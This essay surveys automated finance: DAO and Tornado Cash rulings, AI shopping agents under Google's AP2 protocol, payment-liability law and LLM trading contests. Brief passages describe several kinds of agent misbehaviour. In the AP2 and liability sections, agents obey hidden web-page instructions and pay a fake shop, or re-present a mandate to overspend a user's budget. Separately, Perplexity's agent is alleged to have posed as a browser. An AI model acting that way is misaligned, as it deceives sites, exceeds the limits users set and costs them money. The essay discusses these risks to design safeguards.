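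The CFTC sued the DAO itself for running an unregistered exchange business and failing to check customers' identities. Nobody appeared in court to defend it. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* quotes a lawyer who explains that anyone who did so might have become personally liable as a member. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), Judge William Orrick accepted the CFTC's allegations as true, as courts do when a defendant doesn't appear. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act. He ordered it to pay $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and ordered its website closed.

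Tornado Cash was different because its developers had given up their keys. It is a "mixer", a set of contracts that makes payments harder to trace. A user deposits, say, 100 ether in a pool with other people's money, receives a secret code, and later uses it to withdraw 100 ether to a new address. In 2020 more than 1,100 people took part in a procedure that made the pool contracts impossible to change. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022 because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine anonymously.

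The Treasury's powers covered "property" in which a foreign person had an interest. Willett and his two colleagues held that property must be something that can be owned, and that nobody could own code that nobody could change, remove or keep others from using. The lower court had compared the contracts to a vending machine. Willett answered that the owner of a vending machine can unplug it. He also observed that the sanctions had not stopped the North Koreans from withdrawing their money.

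| | Ooki DAO (2023) | *Van Loon* (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change the program | Token holders, by vote | Nobody |
| What the court had to decide | Whether the group was a "person" that could break the law | Whether the code was "property" that the Treasury could block |
| Answer | Yes, as an unincorporated association | No, because nobody could own it |
| Opposition | None from the defendant | The government defended its sanctions |
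| Result | Penalty, trading ban and closure of the website | Sanctions on the immutable contracts were unlawful |

The rulings are compatible because the Ooki order imposes liability on people who controlled a program through a group, while *Van Loon* protects code that no group controlled. The Ooki order is the weaker precedent because nobody contested the facts. *Van Loon* is also narrow. The court did not decide whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the Treasury could sanction, and the law firm BCLP doubts that the court's reasoning would cover the many DAOs that keep some control. The court considered whether anyone could own the program, not whether the program could own the ether inside it.

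### Rulings and laws since then

The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025, but its developers remained in legal trouble. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted one of them, Roman Storm, of conspiring to operate an illegal money transmitting business, according to the IRS's *Founder of Tornado Cash crypto mixing service convicted* (2025). A developer can therefore face prison over a service even if nobody can own its core contracts. The jury could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. According to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026), a retrial on those charges was set for 26 April 2027, and Storm was still asking the judge to acquit him.

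Members of DAOs face a related risk of personal liability. In November 2024 another judge in the Northern District of California let an investor's lawsuit proceed on the theory that Lido DAO was a general partnership, whose partners can be liable for its debts. Wyoming passed a law that year giving non-profit DAOs with at least 100 members a legal form that protects members from that liability.

Some legislation also requires a DAO's contracts to be "capable of upgrade or amendment", as Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* reports. A DAO that complies can repair a flaw like the one in 2016, but it gives up the protection of *Van Loon*. In the GENIUS Act of 2025, Congress required issuers of dollar-pegged tokens to be able to freeze them when lawfully ordered to, even if the tokens are inside a contract that nobody controls.

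The most recent ruling concerns the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, who tricked other people's trading programs. In April 2023 they placed eight bait transactions on Ethereum that attracted "sandwich" bots, which buy a token just before someone else's large order and sell it after the price rises. The brothers also ran a validator. When its turn came to add a block of transactions to the ledger, they kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with sales of the tokens the bots had just bought. The bots' owners lost about $25 million in 12 seconds.

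After a jury failed to agree, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted the brothers on 16 November 2026. According to UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in alleged $25 million Ethereum fraud case*, she reasoned that fraud requires a material false statement, and that submitting the bait to the public queue was not a promise to process it. She called Ethereum a highly adversarial environment with no terms of use, and stressed that she was not judging the morality of the brothers' actions.

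Navinder Sarao's spoofing also misled other traders, but he did it on a regulated exchange, where a specific law banned it. The owners of the sandwich bots had no comparable rule to rely on and were left with the loss.

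## AI agents that pay for purchases

Nearly every program described so far followed rules that people had written in advance. A person who uses an AI agent to shop gives it a goal and perhaps a budget, and the agent chooses the shop, the goods and when to pay.

By late 2026 several large companies offered personal agents that could pay for purchases, including Meta's Muse, OpenAI's dots, Anthropic's Duet, SpaceX's Grok Bot, Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot (von Thun, *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, 2026). Shoppers seem less keen. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of consumers trusted AI to compare prices but only 11% trusted it to place an order. In another survey, 60% said they would stop using a shopping agent after one mistake.

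### Refilling a fridge for at most $80

Suppose a woman tells her agent to refill her fridge for at most $80, then goes to work. If the agent only has her card number, the grocer sees an ordinary card payment, and her bank cannot tell whether she, the agent or a thief typed the number. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a set of open technical rules meant to solve this problem. The steps below follow its current version, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, with an invented shop and prices.

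The agent first works out what the user wants and drafts two mandates, one covering what it may buy and the other covering payment. AP2 calls them "open" because they set limits without specifying the final basket. The limits might be a total of $80, a choice of three grocers and a deadline of 8 p.m. that day. AP2 recommends the shortest deadline that lets the agent finish the job.

The agent cannot approve these limits for her. She reads and approves them on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, a screen that runs on ordinary code without a language model. She might approve them with a fingerprint on her phone. Her approval produces a digital signature, a code that anyone can check and that stops matching if somebody alters the signed document. The mandates also contain the agent's public key, which lets others check the agent's signatures. A thief who copied the mandates could not use them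 without the matching secret key.

The agent then fills a basket at one of the three grocers for $74.60, including delivery. The grocer's system signs a statement of the goods and the price. The agent creates "closed" mandates for this basket only and signs them with its own key. Each closed mandate contains a hash, a short code calculated from the grocer's statement. If the grocer swapped the chicken for a cheaper one, the hash would no longer match.

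To pay, the agent sends the payment mandate to the firm that holds the woman's card details, such as her bank or a digital wallet. That firm's software checks the signatures and the $80 limit, then issues a payment credential for this purchase, such as a card token, which is a substitute card number that works only under set conditions. The agent passes the credential to the grocer, whose software checks the basket against the limits before the grocer's payment processor takes the money.

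The grocer and the processor each return a signed receipt. Together with the mandates, the receipts show what the woman allowed, what the grocer offered and what the agent accepted. The payment firm needs the total and the payee but not the shopping list, so the list can stay with the grocer.

AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker because a language model can misread an instruction or be tricked. The checks must therefore run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. If the agent tried to buy an unauthorized $95 basket, the payment firm's software should refuse it.

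The arrangement still has some gaps. The agent drafts the mandates, so the woman may sign one that contains a misunderstanding. She might miss it if she approves the document as quickly as Citigroup's trader dismissed his 711 warnings. AP2 forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the shop or payment firm has rejected the earlier attempt. Without this rule, the agent could spend $80 at each of the three grocers. But the rule works only if the agent obeys it, and AP2 is otherwise designed not to trust the agent, so a prudent payment firm would keep its own tally of the spending.

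The largest gap is in checking whether a purchase meets the user's goal. AP2 requires a defined method of checking each type of limit, and software can easily confirm that a $74.60 purchase is under an $80 limit. But software has no comparable test for whether twelve jars of olives meet a request to refill the fridge.

*AP2 Integration* reproduces a sample mandate from AP2's first version that gave software even less to check. The mandate described the task as "Buy concert tickets under $500, close to stage". It had separate fields for the expiry date, the permitted merchant and a requirement that the tickets be refundable, but the $500 limit appeared only in the task description.

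### Rival designs for the same purchase

The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* reports that all four global card schemes have launched frameworks for agents. The main designs cover different parts of the purchase, so a shop may need more than one.

AP2 shows that the customer authorised a particular key, but does not certify who operates the agent that uses it. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* describes how Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol addresses this by putting the agent's signed identity in the headers, the technical details sent to a website with each request. Shops care about an agent's identity because they block many automated visitors. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent had posed as an ordinary browser.

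Mastercard's Agent Pay gives an agent a card token to use within limits that the customer has agreed to. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025. Under this protocol, the customer confirms a purchase in a chat window, and Stripe issues a token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. The shop takes the order through its own systems and remains the seller.

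Coinbase, the American crypto exchange, designed the x402 payment protocol for programs that buy from other programs. The name comes from 402, the web's long-neglected status code for "Payment Required". *When Machines Pay Machines* describes a purchase in which an agent asks a server for data and the server replies with code 402 and a price, such as $0.001. The agent signs a payment, repeats the request with proof of payment, and receives the data.

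Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) reports that x402 payments are made in stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. A third party called a facilitator posts each payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The exchange takes about a second and needs no card or account with the seller.

| Design | How the seller recognises the agent | What limits the spending | If the purchase goes wrong |
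|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Key named in the customer's mandate | Signed limits that the shop and payment firm check | Signed records, but no refund rules of its own |
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Signed identity in the web request | The customer's card arrangements | Card dispute |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Token issued for use by an agent | Limits agreed in advance | Card dispute |
| OpenAI and Stripe | Order arrives through a known platform such as ChatGPT | Token for one shop and a maximum amount | Shop's returns policy or card dispute |
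| x402 | Address of the paying wallet | Limits set in the wallet | No built-in refund |

Eco notes that AP2 can settle stablecoin payments through an extension based on x402, which would combine signed limits with irreversible payments.

### One T-shirt, one taxi and some donations

On 2 March 2026 Santander and Mastercard announced Europe's first live end-to-end payment by an AI agent. According to Santander (2026), the payment passed through the bank's live systems in a controlled environment, within preset limits. The agent bought a T-shirt in Spain, and The Independent's *Santander and Mastercard complete live payment executed by AI agent* (2026) reports that the pilot was not a commercial rollout. The test showed that a bank could process such a payment, but a single purchase provides almost no evidence of how often an agent would choose badly.

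Two days later, Mastercard (2026) announced its first such payment in Singapore, with the banks DBS and UOB. An agent booked a ride to Changi Airport.

In September 2026, the payment company GoCardless began letting donors to Trussell, the food bank charity, set up a direct debit while chatting with an AI agent. The test was part of a programme in which Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises trials of AI with real customers. GoCardless's *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) calls this Britain's first live agentic payment between bank accounts.

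The donor still confirms the payment on a GoCardless screen inside the chat, so the agent explains and persuades but never decides to pay. GoCardless concludes that the trial confirmed its view that bank-to-bank payments suit agents best. This conclusion needs better evidence, because GoCardless makes its money from such payments and does not report how many donors took part.

Instant Checkout, which OpenAI built on the protocol it shares with Stripe, let American ChatGPT users buy from some shops without leaving the chat. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled it back, letting merchants return to their own checkouts and concentrating on helping people find products.

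Coinbase took a different approach. In February 2026 it launched wallets that let an agent hold stablecoins and spend them within limits that the owner sets for each session and each transaction. The agents mostly buy digital services, and Live Bitcoin News' *Coinbase Base records rising AI agent commerce* (2026) lists AI computation, live search, market data and browser sessions.

### The claim of 100 million AI payments

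The largest figures for AI payments come from Base, a blockchain that Coinbase built. The analysis firm Chainalysis reported in mid-2026 that wallets using x402 had made more than 100 million transactions there, according to crypto.news' *Coinbase's x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base*. A blockchain does not record whether an AI, a simple script or a person controls a wallet, so these figures don't support headlines that attributed all 100 million payments to AI agents.

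Much of the early growth came from speculation in a token called PING, according to Ding (2026) in *Agentic Payments Surpass 100M Transactions on Base*. Anyone who wanted to create tokens of PING, a meme coin, had to make an x402 payment, so these payments were real but speculative. Guavy's *Agentic Payments on Base Surpass 100 Million Cumulative Transactions* dates the resulting surge to late 2025.

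Base reported 3.1 million x402 payments worth $1.2 million in the 30 days to 29 May 2026. A full year at that rate would total only about 37 million, so most of the 100 million must come from busier months or a broader count.

Bitquery, which sells blockchain data, counted 18.3 million signed payments worth $2.59 billion on five blockchains in August 2026. Other services use the same payment method, and 88% of the money went through a single contract that moves stablecoins between blockchains. Without that contract, the total was $317 million.

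Bitquery treats very small payments as a sign of an agent, and on that basis agents made 71% of the 18.3 million payments. But two patterns accounted for 83% of those. On Base, one wallet paid the same address about three times a second for 52 days. On Polygon, another blockchain, a few hundred addresses made 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent to a few dozen others.

The ledger cannot show whether the same people owned both the paying and receiving wallets. The Base wallet could belong to a company that pays one supplier very often, but the pattern would also fit a test or an attempt to inflate the figures. The Polygon payments look even less like ordinary purchases.

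Bitquery's summary puts the agents' combined spending on Base and Polygon at about $57,000, but its detailed figures show that amount for the one-cent payments on Polygon alone. The Base wallet paid about 0.7 cents each time, so its 13.2 million payments over 52 days must have added roughly $92,000. Even with that added, the total is tiny beside $2.59 billion.

After removing the two patterns, Bitquery counts about 2.2 million payments a month among thousands of buyers and sellers, which it calls "the honest size of agent commerce". If each payment is a cent or less, they total at most $22,000 a month. The method can undercount, because an agent that bought $74.60 of groceries would look like a person. In effect, Bitquery has measured the market for tiny automated payments, and nobody has a comparable count of agents' larger purchases.

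The median seller on Base collected $2.50 in August, and fewer than 6% of July's sellers received any payment in August. Of the around 1,300 sellers that took at least ten payments in July, about three-quarters were still trading in August. This small group is the best evidence that some customers keep coming back. Solana, a sixth blockchain, showed a wider spread of buyers and sellers, but Bitquery is less sure that the payments it counted there were x402 payments.

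### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong

The US federal rule Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A customer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of noticing loses at most $50. For AI agents, the definition of "unauthorised" matters more than this limit. A transfer is unauthorised only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer did not benefit from it.

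The definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave a card, code or other means of access, until the customer tells the bank that this person may no longer use it. Under the official commentary, this exclusion applies even if the person exceeds the authority the customer gave. A father who lends his daughter a debit card for $80 of groceries is liable if she spends $300.

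Regulation E defines a person as a human or an organisation, so an AI agent is not one. A bank could argue that the customer made the payment herself with a tool, or that she gave access to the company that runs the agent. Either argument would leave her with the loss. She has a much better case if a thief steals the agent's key, because the commentary treats access obtained by fraud or robbery as unauthorised.

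The hardest case is when an agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and pays a fake shop, because the agent had authority to pay and the fraudster never held the card. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) lists protection from errors and abuse among the unresolved questions for such systems in the United States.

Credit cards come under a separate rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. But use by someone who appears to have the cardholder's permission counts as authorised. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that never arrive or do not match what the seller agreed to supply. The card networks' own rules offer similar protection for debit cards.

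Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it. A bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the customer loses at most £35 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, and its record that someone used her card or code is not necessarily enough. EU law is similar, with a limit of €50.

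This system does not suit agents well. The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear whether the customer, the AI developer, the payment firm or the merchant is liable. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, asks who "initiated" a payment when an agent acts on its own. It adds that a regulated firm that starts payments from customers' bank accounts would remain responsible for its own systems.

Britain and the EU require strong customer authentication for most online payments. The customer must prove her identity in two independent ways, such as with a phone she owns and a fingerprint, and her approval must be tied to a specific amount and payee. A mandate that lets an AI agent spend up to $80 at one named grocer might meet the amount and payee rule if the bank reserves the full $80, but a mandate that lets the agent choose among three grocers would not.

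The agent could ask the shopper to approve the final basket, though this removes much of the benefit of using an agent. The rules don't require strong authentication for some payments, such as very small ones and those that a merchant collects under an earlier mandate. Payment firms have good reason to be careful, because they generally bear the loss from an unauthorised payment if they failed to ask for strong authentication when they should have.

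Applied to the fridge, the rules suggest the following answers, none of which is settled law:

| What goes wrong | American debit card | British card | Stablecoin wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted food, within the limit | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Agent spends more than the limit | Customer, if the agent had general access to the card | Probably the payment firm | Customer, unless the wallet blocks it |
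| Fake shop sends nothing | Shop or its bank, after a card dispute | Shop or its bank, after a card dispute | Customer |
| Thief takes over the agent | Bank, above the customer's capped share | Bank, above £35 | Customer, unless the wallet firm has promised a refund |

Buyers in Britain and the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, so they could undo many of an agent's poor choices. This right does not cover goods that spoil quickly, such as fresh food.

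Developers can build more protection into stablecoin payments. Bitquery found a checkout contract on Base that holds the buyer's money until the merchant collects it and allows refunds. In August, the contract had 70 refunds and more than 168,000 completed payments. Bitquery takes the low refund rate as a sign that buyers were satisfied, though some may not have known how to get their money back.

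### What a signed mandate proves

Payment firms argue that signed mandates remove most of this uncertainty. PayPal describes them as "dispute-grade evidence" for merchants and "non-repudiable proof of intent" for consumers, meaning the signer cannot plausibly deny having signed.

There is a strong case for using mandates to settle several kinds of dispute. A mandate can show that a customer approved a purchase they later denied, that a shop changed the price after the agent accepted it, or that a payment firm let through a $95 basket despite an $80 limit. Today these disputes often depend on incomplete records held by companies with opposing interests.

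The main objection, from Pinsent Masons, is that a user who gives an agent a budget of £100 a month has not specifically authorised any individual payment. Freshfields (2026) uses the example of a user who asks for a holiday in Argentina below a certain price, paid for with whichever card earns the most rewards. The request does not specify the flight times, the hotel or whether the booking is refundable, so the user's signature proves that she accepted the price limit but not that she agreed to what the agent chose on those points.

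The objection does not make every agent payment unauthorised, because British law allows a customer to consent to a series of payments, as with direct debits. But direct debits also carry a right to a refund, and AP2 has no equivalent. The current version of AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but does not cover how they are resolved.

The first version was more ambitious. *Protocol Deep Dive* quotes its aim of placing liability on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, and on the agent only if one of the agent's "load-bearing" decisions was wrong. Because an agent ordinarily has no money of its own, finding it liable would not determine which company had to pay.

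Better proof of authorization may leave some customers worse off. If courts treated a signed mandate the way Article 4A treats a company's agreed security procedure, a valid signature could bind a customer to everything her agent chose within the mandate's limits.

The checks also protect less than their number suggests, because the shop and the payment firm both compare the purchase with limits the customer signed in a single step. If the agent misunderstood the request and the customer missed the mistake, the purchase would pass every later check, much as Citibank's three approvers all approved a mistaken payment on Revlon's loan because they shared the same misunderstanding.

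A mandate can therefore show what the customer signed and whether the agent stayed within it. Who should pay for a bad choice within those limits is a policy question. A regulator could give customers a short period to reverse agents' purchases, or make the agent's provider pay when the agent clearly misreads instructions. Either rule would raise costs for shops or providers, which would probably pass some of them on to customers.

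### Britain and the EU reconsider the rules

On 30 October 2026, the four British regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents. The four are the FCA and the competition, data protection and communications regulators.

Lewis Silkin reports that the regulators welcomed such agents but warned of fraud, unexpected sharing of personal data and misleading recommendations. They asked businesses to consider how a customer gives an agent permission to act and how she knows when it is acting for her. They also asked who is responsible if something goes wrong, how the customer can put it right, and how businesses disclose commercial interests that influence an agent's recommendations. The fridge's agent, for example, could stay within $80 and still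 favour a grocer that pays its provider a commission.

The regulators followed this with a joint letter to ministers on 16 November (DRCF, 2026). Eight days later the FCA set out its own expectations of firms. The Paypers reports that the FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an AI agent controls, and what liabilities this could create. A bank could reasonably refuse such payments for now.

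British regulators dealt with Meta's Muse soon after it launched in the country. According to The Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), Meta changed its consumer terms after talks with the competition regulator and agreed to a voluntary monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator.

Changes to the payment rules themselves will take longer. The Treasury planned to consult on new rules for payment services and electronic money. Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* reports that the FCA is considering with the Treasury whether the rules need to change for payments by AI agents. Pinsent Masons suggests that authorisation could be split into stages, beginning with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits.

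In November 2025 the European Parliament and EU governments provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would require payment firms to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as those firms. This requirement would probably not cover a customer whose agent is tricked into buying from a fake shop. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would have extended the eight-week refund right for direct debits to other payments that a merchant initiates. Such a right could cover some agents' purchases, depending on how the merchant collects the money.

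Neither reform applies directly to the company that supplies the AI. In a YouGov survey commissioned by GoCardless, 44% of respondents thought the agent's provider should correct a payment made to the wrong business or for the wrong amount. GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) points out that general-purpose AI tools are not covered by the rules that give customers of banks and payment firms a way to complain. GoCardless is regulated and competes for the same customers' trust, so it has an interest in drawing attention to this gap. The FCA plans to publish its evaluation of the live tests, including the Trussell donations, in the first quarter of 2027.

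## Language models that trade with real money

A trading agent can lose its whole budget and deliver nothing, while even a shopping agent that chooses badly delivers some groceries. A few weeks of results are little help in predicting whether a trading agent will lose everything. In October 2025 the American AI start-up Nof1 began Alpha Arena, a public contest in which six language models each traded crypto derivatives with $10,000, without anyone approving their orders.

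### What the models could do

The contest ran on Hyperliquid, the exchange that had handled more than half of the record liquidations eight days earlier. The models traded perpetual futures on six coins, including bitcoin and ether. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reports that a program sent each model two texts every two or three minutes.

One text, which Nof1 has not published, contained fixed instructions on fees, position sizes and reply format. The other listed recent prices, technical indicators such as moving averages, and the model's own account and open positions. It presented this data "so you can discover alpha", where alpha is traders' word for a return above the market's. The models received no news, and their open positions were the only record they had of their earlier decisions. Their only goal was to maximise profit.

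A model could buy to open a position, sell to open one (a bet that the price would fall), hold, or close. It chose the coin, the amount and the leverage, which is the ratio of the position's size to the margin behind it. The maximum leverage was 20, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Each new position needed an exit plan with one price for taking the profit and another for cutting the loss. The model could not add to or reduce an open position.

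One trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how much risk these rules allowed. On 19 October, with about $10,260 in its account, Claude bought 0.62 bitcoin at $108,026 with 20 times leverage, a position worth about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000, or at $106,361 if the price fell. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes the program consulted Claude 443 times, and each time Claude held. Bitcoin then reached $111,000 and the position closed automatically. The 2.8% rise in bitcoin had earned roughly $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account. Shortly before the sale, Claude's three open positions totaled more than seven times the value of its account.

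### Final balances, trades and fees

The season ended on 3 November 2025 after 17 days. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives each model's profit or loss, from which the final balances follow:

| Model | Final balance | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | $12,232 | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | $6,919 | −30.8% |
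| Grok 4 (xAI) | $5,469 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | $4,329 | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | $3,733 | −62.7% |

Together the six lost 28% of the $60,000. Between 25% and 30% of each model's trades made money.

Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, while Claude made only 38 trades. Qwen made 43 and paid $1,654, the most of any model, because its positions were large. Fees took about two-fifths of what Qwen would otherwise have gained, but they account for less than a quarter of Gemini's loss, most of which came from misjudging prices.

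Fees had been a bigger problem in Nof1's trial runs, where the models took many tiny profits that the fees erased. In response, Nof1 rewrote the prompt to ask for exit plans and fewer, larger positions, and introduced leverage. These changes reduced the cost of overtrading but made each mistake more expensive.

The trial runs also showed how sensitive the models were to how the prompt was written. When Nof1 listed prices from newest to oldest, several models read them in the opposite order, even with a note explaining it, and mistook a rising market for a falling one. Using both "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing made some models hesitate. An ordinary trading program would have neither problem, because a programmer fixes the meaning of each number once.

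### The later seasons

Nof1 held Season 1.5 from 20 November to early December 2025. Eight models traded tokens that track American technology shares and the Nasdaq 100 index. Each model traded four accounts of $10,000, for a total of $320,000 across all models. One account used the standard prompt, another required strict limits on losses, and a third allowed maximum leverage. In the fourth, the model had access to its rivals' balances and rankings.

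Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* reports that only six of the 32 accounts finished with a profit and that their combined value fell by about a third. xAI's Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.59% in the contest where it had information about its rivals and 12.11% across all four contests, according to Sina. It made 158 trades in that contest, while Qwen, which had traded sparingly a month earlier, made 1,418.

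Season 2 had not started by late November 2026. Nof1 plans to let the models search the web, think longer about each decision and take several steps before trading, and it will test a model of its own. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Business Standard that just giving a language model money and letting it trade does not work yet.

### How long a record would have to be

Asianet Newsable wrote that the first season strengthened the view that Chinese AI systems were beginning to rival American ones, since the only two winners were Chinese. Nof1 had warned that early successes might be luck, and a short calculation supports that warning.

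Suppose an agent beats the market through skill by an average of 10 percentage points a year. Its annual lead has a standard deviation of 20 points, so in a typical year it might be 10 points behind or 30 ahead. Luck partly cancels out over time, and the uncertainty about the average lead falls to 20 points divided by the square root of the number of years. Under a common test, the average lead must be at least twice that uncertainty, which an agent without skill would achieve about once in 40 attempts. A 10-point lead therefore needs a record of (2 × 20 ÷ 10)² = 16 years to pass.

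| True average lead over the market | Record needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points a year | 64 years |
| 10 points a year | 16 years |
| 20 points a year | 4 years |
| 40 points a year | 1 year |

Even after that long, an agent with exactly this much skill would have only about a 50% chance of passing the test. A 17-day record would be long enough only if the agent's lead were about 185 points a year.

Leverage makes the problem worse. If an account holds positions worth five times its balance in a coin whose price has a standard deviation of 50% a year, luck alone moves the account by about 54% over 17 days. Qwen's 22% gain is less than half of that. The contest's end date also mattered. Protos reports that Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money by 27 October, and a week later most of the gain was gone.

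Luck averages out faster across unrelated bets, so a trader who places hundreds of them can demonstrate skill sooner. The models in Alpha Arena bet on six coins that tend to rise and fall together, so 238 trades provide much less evidence of skill than 238 unrelated bets would.

Running each model once adds another source of luck, because a language model chooses its words partly at random and may trade differently on the same data. In simulated trading, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, found that two runs of the same model ended 5.2 points apart on average when they differed only in the random seed, the number that sets those random choices. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, so a ranking based on one run of each model would often change if the test were repeated.

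### A model that has already read the news

Backtesting, or replaying old prices to see how a strategy would have done, offers a much longer record than any contest. This works reasonably well for an ordinary program, which uses only its rules and the data it receives. But a language model is also trained on data its developer collected before a date called the training cutoff.

Suppose a researcher gives a model the prices and headlines up to mid-February 2020 and asks whether to hold airline shares. A model trained on text from 2021, including thousands of accounts of the pandemic, may sell the airlines and buy a video-call company because it associates 2020 with empty airports, even if it recalls no share prices. The backtest would count this as a good decision, although it relied on information that wasn't available in February 2020.

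Wang tested this directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model's guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. For periods after its training cutoff, the correlation dropped to 0.25, and the margin of error included zero.

Headlines can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so they pair a 4:05 p.m. headline with the 4:00 p.m. closing price. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data, buying a share after good company news and betting against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 0.067% when headlines were released at their actual times and trades were made at the next opening. Nearly all of the apparent profit came from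 178 headlines published after the market closed.

### Tests that the models could not have studied for

Wang's own benchmark, published in November 2026, is designed to avoid both problems. An agent manages a simulated $100,000, investing in up to ten of 56 large American companies and making decisions once every five trading days. The benchmark tested six models from four developers on a rising market (January to November 2026), the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. For three of the models, all of the 2026 data came after their training cutoffs.

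In 91 runs, no agent earned a statistically significant alpha. In the median run, 78% of the return came from being in the market and from favouring certain kinds of shares, such as recent winners. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision for a random share from the same industry on the same day. The agents' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. They tended to buy the shares with the best news, but in tests with two of the models they earned just as much when Wang removed the headlines.

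The study's runs last about a year, which by the calculation above is too short to detect modest skill, so "no significant alpha" does not rule out alpha in some models. The study also left out the largest commercial models. The comparison with random shares is stronger evidence because it draws on many decisions.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did include the strongest models. It gave nine of them Chinese share data for 2022 and 2023, had each develop and revise a trading strategy as program code, and then ran the final version on 2024 data. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held every share in equal amounts. This was a backtest, and models this recent have probably read about 2024. That knowledge should have helped them, so their failure is more informative than a success would have been.

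Live contests have had similar results. The blog Flat Circle followed 11 of them and found at least one profitable model in each, as would be expected by chance among several competitors. The median model made money in only two.

Some evidence is more favorable to the models. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund run on language models, tests whether they can predict company earnings. In the fourth quarter of 2025, ChatGPT got the direction right 68% of the time. The firm has an interest in the result, and a correct forecast earns nothing if the share price already reflects it. Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the contest agents would do better inside a good hedge fund, with its private research and faster trading. That is plausible, but nobody outside such a fund could check it. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, expects anyone whose agent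 starts to win to keep quiet about it.

### 3,505 accounts with their owners' money

Nof1 set the rules of Alpha Arena and supplied the money the agents traded. The largest record of agents losing their users' money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day trading tournament that began on 26 February 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), who work for the company that ran the tournament, describe it in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*.

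Users put ether into 3,505 vaults, and in each vault an agent built on a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins, tokens whose value depends mostly on popularity. Users adjusted five sliders for settings such as risk and trade size, and could add written instructions. The agent could buy, sell or wait about every five minutes.

The median vault ended with 49% of its owner's deposits, and 16.2% of vaults made a profit. But users withdrew 92% of all the ether they had deposited, so the larger vaults must have lost a much smaller share of their deposits.

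One cause of the agents' losses was the 2.3% fee on every trade. Buying and then selling costs about 4.5%, so an agent that did this 15 times with its whole balance would lose half of it even if prices never moved. The agents also crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of them bought a token called FEET within an hour. Of the 82 launch-day buyers who still held it when the researchers checked, 89% were losing money. The organisers deliberately set a high fee and regularly eliminated the weakest token, so these results are a poor guide to how the same agents would do with ordinary shares.

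The company's next system had agents trade perpetual futures on Hyperliquid from June 2026, mostly with simulated money at live prices. The main fault was the agents' use of leverage. They chose a median of five times in both calm and volatile markets, and the share of positions forcibly liquidated rose from 0.7% in the calmest conditions to 4.3% in the most volatile. Over a four-day comparison in August, 41% of the agents' completed trades made money, compared with 50% for human retail traders on the same exchange. Real accounts would probably have done worse, because the simulation charged no funding costs and liquidated positions later than the real exchange would.

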